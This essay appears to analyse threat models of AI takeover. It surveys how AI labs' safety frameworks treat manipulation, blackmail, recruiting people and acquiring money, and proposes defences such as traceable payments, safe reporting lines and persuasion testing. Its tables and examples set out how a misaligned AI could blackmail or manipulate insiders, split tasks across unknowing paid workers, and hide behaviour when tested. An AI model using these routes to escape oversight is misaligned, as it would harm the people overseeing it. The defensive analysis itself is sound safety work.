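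Spies have still used blackmail successfully. In 1954 Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, having sex with men, and used the pictures to blackmail him. He passed them naval secrets for about seven years, and they also paid him. For most of that time he was back in London, where he could have gone to the police. But sex between men was a crime in Britain too, which strengthened the threat, because reporting the blackmail would have meant confessing to an offence.

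### Whether to use this history at all

A sceptic could reject the whole comparison with human rulers because every ruler on record had human intelligence, needed other people's work and died within a few decades. Those limits may explain why coercion took so much effort and why rulers had to bargain. Farmers don't learn to control cattle by studying how one bull dominates another. If an AI were as far beyond people as farmers are beyond cattle, it might use methods with no historical precedent, and the history of slavery or dictatorship could give people false confidence about which methods would take it too much effort.

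This argument is good for a highly independent AI in the holding stage, but weaker for the early stage, when the AI needs help from particular people who can report it. A cleverer AI would be better at choosing and handling those people, but they would still have families, debts and consciences. The early stage is also when defences have the best chance of working. History is therefore a reasonable source of ideas about how an AI might recruit people and where they might resist, but the fact that human rulers found a method inefficient is a poor reason to rule it out for an AI.

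### What AI companies and experts plan for

A threat model describes how someone or something could cause harm, including the steps it would take and the resources it would need. AI companies use threat models to decide what to test before they release a system.

In its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version published in 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the framework and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

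An anonymous safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that this was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than a risk like chemical weapons. Another expert told Fortune it was a mistake, given that language models were becoming more persuasive. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of topics for further research.

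The risk has since returned as "harmful manipulation," one of the four categories in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. But OpenAI calls its approach to this category exploratory and has not set severity levels for it. The company still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

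OpenAI deals with threats under a different heading, loss of control, which covers anything a model does on its own that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. That would include blackmailing someone for money but not earning money lawfully and using it to hire people, although an AI could gain power that way. OpenAI's top tier does include the ability to acquire resources, as an example of what a model that outperformed the world's leading experts could do while people were trying to stop it. Much less capable AI agents already hire people when nobody tries to stop them.

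Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but still labels it exploratory. It recommends the same level of security as for cyberattacks, and no higher, on the grounds that manipulation does its harm slowly and society can defend itself.

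Those reasons make sense for propaganda aimed at millions of people, but not for a model that persuades one engineer to give it a password, which could take an afternoon. In addition, the manipulation threshold concerns people who misuse a model. Google DeepMind handles misaligned models separately, with a new warning level for models whose stealth and knowledge of their own situation might let them undermine human control. When a model reaches that level, the company must regularly assess its risks, including those from the company's own use of it. According to an outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new levels are an improvement, but the company still relies on its own judgement with little external accountability.

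Anthropic focuses on what its models could do inside powerful organisations. Its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes models that use their access to AI developers or governments to "manipulate decision-making" or plant security flaws. According to the news site SOFX, Anthropic considered eight routes to catastrophe. One is manipulating government decisions, and most of the others involve tampering with code, data or research. None is specifically about paying, recruiting or blackmailing people, even though Anthropic ran the best-known blackmail experiment. Blackmail could still be a step in several of them.

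Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, called its first threat model "Sabotage". By August the company was using the broader heading of misalignment in high-stakes situations and had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". It attributed the increase to a series of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

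The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers the widest range of means. It lists persuasion among seven abilities that could help an AI escape control, and says that AI agents could order presents for people they wanted to influence, or blackmail them. It also says that how much damage an AI could do depends partly on whether it is allowed to make payments and open accounts. But it doesn't turn these points into step-by-step scenarios, and it identifies the lack of detailed threat modelling as a major gap in the evidence on loss of control.

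| Source | Manipulation | Blackmail | Recruiting people | Gaining money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A category of its own, without tiers | Falls under loss of control, as extortion | No separate tier | Theft counts; acquiring resources is an example in the top tier |
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory threshold for misuse by people | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | No separate threshold |
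| Anthropic, February 2026 | Manipulation of decisions in powerful organisations | Not one of the eight routes | Not one of the eight routes | Not one of the eight routes |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Covered at length | Mentioned as something agents could do | Mentions people who might help an AI on purpose | Covered as a matter of permissions |

The largest gap is between rules on misuse, which cover people who use an AI to do harm, and rules on misalignment, which mainly cover an AI that does harm by itself. Neither may cover a misaligned AI with a human accomplice. Anthropic (2025), for example, excluded from its pilot risk report any threat in which people's intentional harmful acts play a central role. That kept the report focused on the model's own behaviour, but an AI in the early stage would have good reason to look for people willing to carry out the harmful acts.

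### What to specify for each means

For each method, a more complete threat model would list what the AI must already have to use it, which people it needs, and what might reveal it. The table separates private blackmail from open force because they leave different traces.

| Means | What the AI must already have | People it needs | What could give it away | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | A damaging secret and a private way to contact the victim | One or two people with access that it lacks | A report from a victim; searches through staff emails | Safe reporting; keeping personal data away from AI agents |
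| Open threats and force | Weapons, or control of systems that people depend on | Suppliers, and soldiers if it has no machine enforcers | Purchases, laboratory orders, break-ins to computer networks | Security for laboratories, weapons and power grids |
| Payment | Money, and an account or someone to hold one | Many workers, perhaps with a human front man | Payments that lead back to one source; odd jobs that fit together | Traceable payments and identity checks |
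| Persuasion | Long or repeated contact with its targets | A few insiders, or a large sympathetic public | The same arguments in many conversations; staff who stop checking its work | Testing and disclosure; reviewers who don't talk to the AI |
| Doing without people | Robots, energy and a supply of chips | Fewer each year | A falling share of essential work that needs people | Tracking dependence; back-ups that people can run |

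Mowshowitz objects that defending only against moves we can describe in detail is doomed, because a capable AI may find others. This is a good reason to keep general protections as well, such as limits on what an AI can access and a reliable way to shut it down. But detailed threat models help people decide what to monitor. A bank, for example, needs to know which patterns of payments are suspicious before it can look for them.

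### Traceable payments and identity checks

An AI that wanted to break into a laboratory could pay one person to photograph the back door, another to collect a parcel and a third to rent a van. Each job would look harmless, and the three workers wouldn't need to know about each other. If every AI agent had to be registered to a legally responsible person or company, and every payment carried the agent's registration, a bank or job site could see that the three jobs had the same employer. The workers could also find out that they were working for an AI, which applicants on RentAHuman usually couldn't.

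The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose AI agents post a million jobs a month and 100 of them serve a dangerous project. A check that flags 90% of the dangerous jobs and 1% of the harmless ones would flag 90 dangerous jobs and about 10,000 harmless ones. Investigators would have to look at more than a hundred harmless jobs for each dangerous one. A bank would also learn a lot about its customers' private business.

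An AI could also pay someone to let it use their name. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models can't yet reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing, but criminals already get past such checks with faked videos. Human money launderers are also rarely caught. The United Nations estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the world's criminal money. Tracing payments would probably work best against an AI that needed to pay many people over several months, because each payment is another chance to make a mistake.

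These rules could backfire if they prevented an AI from earning money openly. Barnett, Salib and Goldstein all argue that lawful income gives an AI a reason to remain peaceful. Traceable accounts would still allow this, since an AI could keep its earnings as long as people could see where the money went.

### Safe ways to report a threat or an offer

An AI that makes twenty attempts at blackmail, each with a 5% chance that the victim reports it, has a 64% chance of being discovered. If better protection for victims raised the reporting rate to 15%, the chance would be 96%. The AI might then decide that blackmail is too risky. These figures assume that victims decide independently and that someone takes the first report seriously.

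Victims often keep quiet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, victims of AI-driven fraud hesitate to report it out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Vassall's case suggests that victims need to know investigators will keep their secret and won't prosecute them for it, and that they need someone other than their own manager to tell. They may also need forgiveness for small favours they have already done, because a blackmailer often starts by asking for one and then threatens to reveal that too.

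People who helped an AI for money could be offered a similar way out. Competition authorities in many countries grant immunity from prosecution to the first member of a price-fixing cartel who confesses, which gives every member a reason to distrust the others. But immunity lets guilty people go free, and some may help an AI because they expect to be forgiven later. Offering it only to people who come forward before investigators find them would reduce this problem.

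An AI that could read a company's email might see a report before the people running the reporting line do, so the line should use telephones or paper that the company's AI systems can't reach. An AI could also flood the line with false reports. An easier precaution is to make blackmail harder by limiting which messages an AI can read. In Anthropic's experiment, the model learned of the executive's affair from emails it could read. Most office tasks don't require an AI to read everyone's private messages, though an assistant that can't read them will be less useful.

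### Testing and disclosing persuasion

Labels on AI-generated text do little to reduce manipulation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that people who know a lot about AI are deceived as easily as anyone else. Labels on AI-made videos raised the share that viewers correctly identified, but only from 10.7% to 21.6%. Disclosure may be more useful to investigators, who could use it to discover that one system was behind a thousand apparently separate supporters.

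Companies can also test how manipulative a model is before they release it. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method in which researchers first record what participants think, then randomly assign them to material without AI, an AI explicitly steered towards manipulation, or an AI without that explicit steering. They then measure changes in attitudes and behaviour. This separates how well a model manipulates people from how often it tries. How often it tries matters more for misalignment, because a model that manipulates people without being told to is already a problem.

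Such tests don't show what an AI could do to its own developers. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) argue that employees are often the weakest part of a company's security, and that a misaligned model inside the company could manipulate them to escape oversight. They propose that developers make a safety case, a structured argument that this won't happen. A developer could try to show that the model can't manipulate employees, that safeguards would stop it, or that it wouldn't try.

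The first of those claims may already be hard to defend. In one experiment cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 108 people worked with long documents and could earn $30 for doing well. Thirty minutes with an AI that was trying to sabotage their work raised their error rate by 40 percentage points. The participants weren't security staff, and the experiment didn't compare the AI with a human saboteur, but the task resembled office work much more than a conversation about politics does.

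A short test can't reproduce the attachment that some people formed to GPT-4o over months, and researchers can't ethically manipulate someone for a year to study the effects. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. A model trained to be less manipulative may learn to deceive people in ways that are harder to detect, or become a worse teacher because it avoids trying to change anyone's mind.

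### Tracking how far AI depends on people

People would have more warning of a change in an AI's behaviour if they knew when it was about to stop needing them. Current statistics don't show when that will happen. The share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025, but that measures how much people use AI and is little guide to whether AI could manage without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that data on AI use by occupation are scarce, especially outside the United States.

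A government could measure AI's independence from people more directly by asking a chip factory or power company to run part of its operation for a week with no human help and recording how far output fell. It could repeat the test each year and count the people whose absence would stop production. It could also test how well people manage without AI, since they may lose that ability. In one study, doctors who had used AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

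These tests would cost money and interrupt production, and companies might not want competitors to see the results. An AI could also use a public list of essential workers to choose whom to replace or bribe first. Measuring dependence would protect people only if a fall in dependence led to action. A government would have to decide in advance what to do at a given level, such as requiring human operators in power stations even when machines were cheaper. It would have to keep to that rule while rival countries saved money by ignoring it.

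### What a model built only around force would miss

California's law on advanced AI, which OpenAI's framework follows, concerns catastrophes such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. An AI would cause no such incident by lawfully hiring 10,000 people over three years, or by becoming the trusted adviser of every minister in a government. A defender who waited for an attack would see nothing wrong until the AI had the money and access to carry one out.

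People who helped an AI seek control might not think they were doing anything wrong. Some would be doing an ordinary job for ordinary pay. Others might be fond of the AI, believe it deserved more freedom, or think they were serving a good cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that people with strong emotional attachments to AI systems will try to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. In simulations by Lynch and colleagues, models coached people to disclose confidential information as whistleblowers. This coaching could be admirable if the company was hiding a crime, but a misaligned AI could use the same method to turn an honest employee against anyone obstructing it.

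Such helpers are difficult to guard against because a free society can't treat everyone who likes an AI, or works for one, as a suspect. Restricting what any one person can do is more practical. If copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, requires approval from two people who don't know each other, an AI would have to win over both. Requiring two approvals also slows down ordinary work, so companies will be reluctant to do it for more than a few important actions.

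### What a model built only around trade would miss

An AI that trades peacefully may change its methods without changing its goals. If its chance of winning rises, a takeover may become worth attempting. Years of honest dealing would be evidence of what the AI preferred when its chance was lower, but they wouldn't show what it would do once that chance had risen.

The same can happen when the value of trade falls, as the value of trade with the Cherokee did before the United States removed them. For an AI, the equivalent change might be a robot factory that replaces its human suppliers. Someone who looked only at the AI's payment record would not notice this change, because the AI would never have missed a payment.

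A threat model that includes trade should therefore include the conditions under which an AI would gain more from conflict than from trade. Analysts could track the AI's independence, its chance of winning a conflict and how much it would lose in one. Some investments would be especially revealing, because an AI that wanted to keep trading would have little reason to buy the only factory that made spare parts for its rivals' drones, or to build a second power supply that people couldn't switch off.

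Such purchases can be innocent. Hospitals have back-up generators, and companies often buy their suppliers. An AI that feared an attack might also prepare to defend itself without planning to start a war, and people who responded by cutting off its trade would give it more reason to fight. An early rule about which assets an AI may own would reduce this danger. The AI would know in advance what people would treat as hostile, and people could enforce the rule while they were still stronger.
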